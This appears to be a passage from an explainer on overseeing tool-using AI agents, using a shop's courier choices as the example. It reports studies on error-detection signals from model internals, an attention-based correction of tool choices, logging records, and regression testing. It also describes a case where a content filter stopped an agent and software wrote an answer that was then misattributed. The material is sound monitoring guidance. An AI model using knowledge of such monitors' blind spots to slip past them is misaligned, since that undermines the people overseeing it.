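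Even at 0.78, the signal would be a weak alarm. If 3% of calls were wrong and the scores of right and wrong calls followed bell curves of equal width, checking the riskiest tenth of calls would catch about 40% of the errors, and about seven in eight of the flagged calls would be correct. The estimates are also uncertain because each model made only 13 to 61 errors, too few for the researchers to set an alarm threshold. They tested single requests on open models and say the signal needs more testing before anyone uses it as a safeguard.

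*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, June 2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its prompt as it writes. In 198 cases where one of three small models chose the wrong tool, the correct tool's documentation had received the most attention 80% of the time, compared with 21% expected by chance. So the models had usually not overlooked the right tool. Moving that tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of these failures, which suggests that presentation was not the main cause.

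Chen also reports an AUROC of 0.787 for attention measured before the call. But that signal compares the correct tool with the others, and an overseer of a live agent doesn't know which tool is correct. Another version doesn't need the correct answer. When the model was unsure, this version replaced its choice with whichever of its top three tools had received the most attention. This raised the share of correct tool names from 78.0% to 89.9% on single requests but lowered accuracy by 27 points in a test with several steps. It also doesn't correct arguments, so it could pick the right refund tool and leave the refund amount wrong.

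Both methods need access to the model's internals. If the shop uses a closed model, it doesn't have that access and has to judge the agent by its behaviour, which requires good records.

### What to log and when to test again

Suppose courier A's share of parcels jumps from 20% to 45% in a week. The agent's choices alone can't explain the change. For every call, the shop should record these items:

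| Record | What the shop can check |
|---|---|
| Candidate list | Whether the other couriers were available to the agent |
| Order of the list | Whether courier A had moved to a favoured place |
| Documentation version | Whether anyone had changed a description or schema |
| Model version | Whether the provider had changed the model |
| Choice, arguments and result | What the agent did and whether it worked |

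The full documentation is long, so the shop can save each version once and log only its identifier. It should also record the version of its own instructions and any human approval.

The log also has to separate the model's output from text the application added. Wang and colleagues found that a provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of the 58 runs in one collection. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled these runs mostly blamed other agents. If the log doesn't record that the filter stopped the agent, a developer might spend days correcting the wrong prompt.

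The shop should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, its instructions, the tool list or any tool's documentation. It should also test on a regular schedule, because some changes come without notice. In *BiasBusters*, the researchers discovered the unannounced update to DeepSeek's model only because they had repeated their test.

Running a small, fixed set of requests every week would serve this purpose. A larger set lets the shop detect smaller changes. If courier A normally gets 20% of 500 independent test choices, a difference of more than about 5 points between two runs is unlikely to be chance. With 50 choices, the difference has to be about 16 points. When a run differs by more than this, the shop can return to the previous model version if the provider still offers it. If not, it can have a person confirm more of the agent's actions until it finds the cause.
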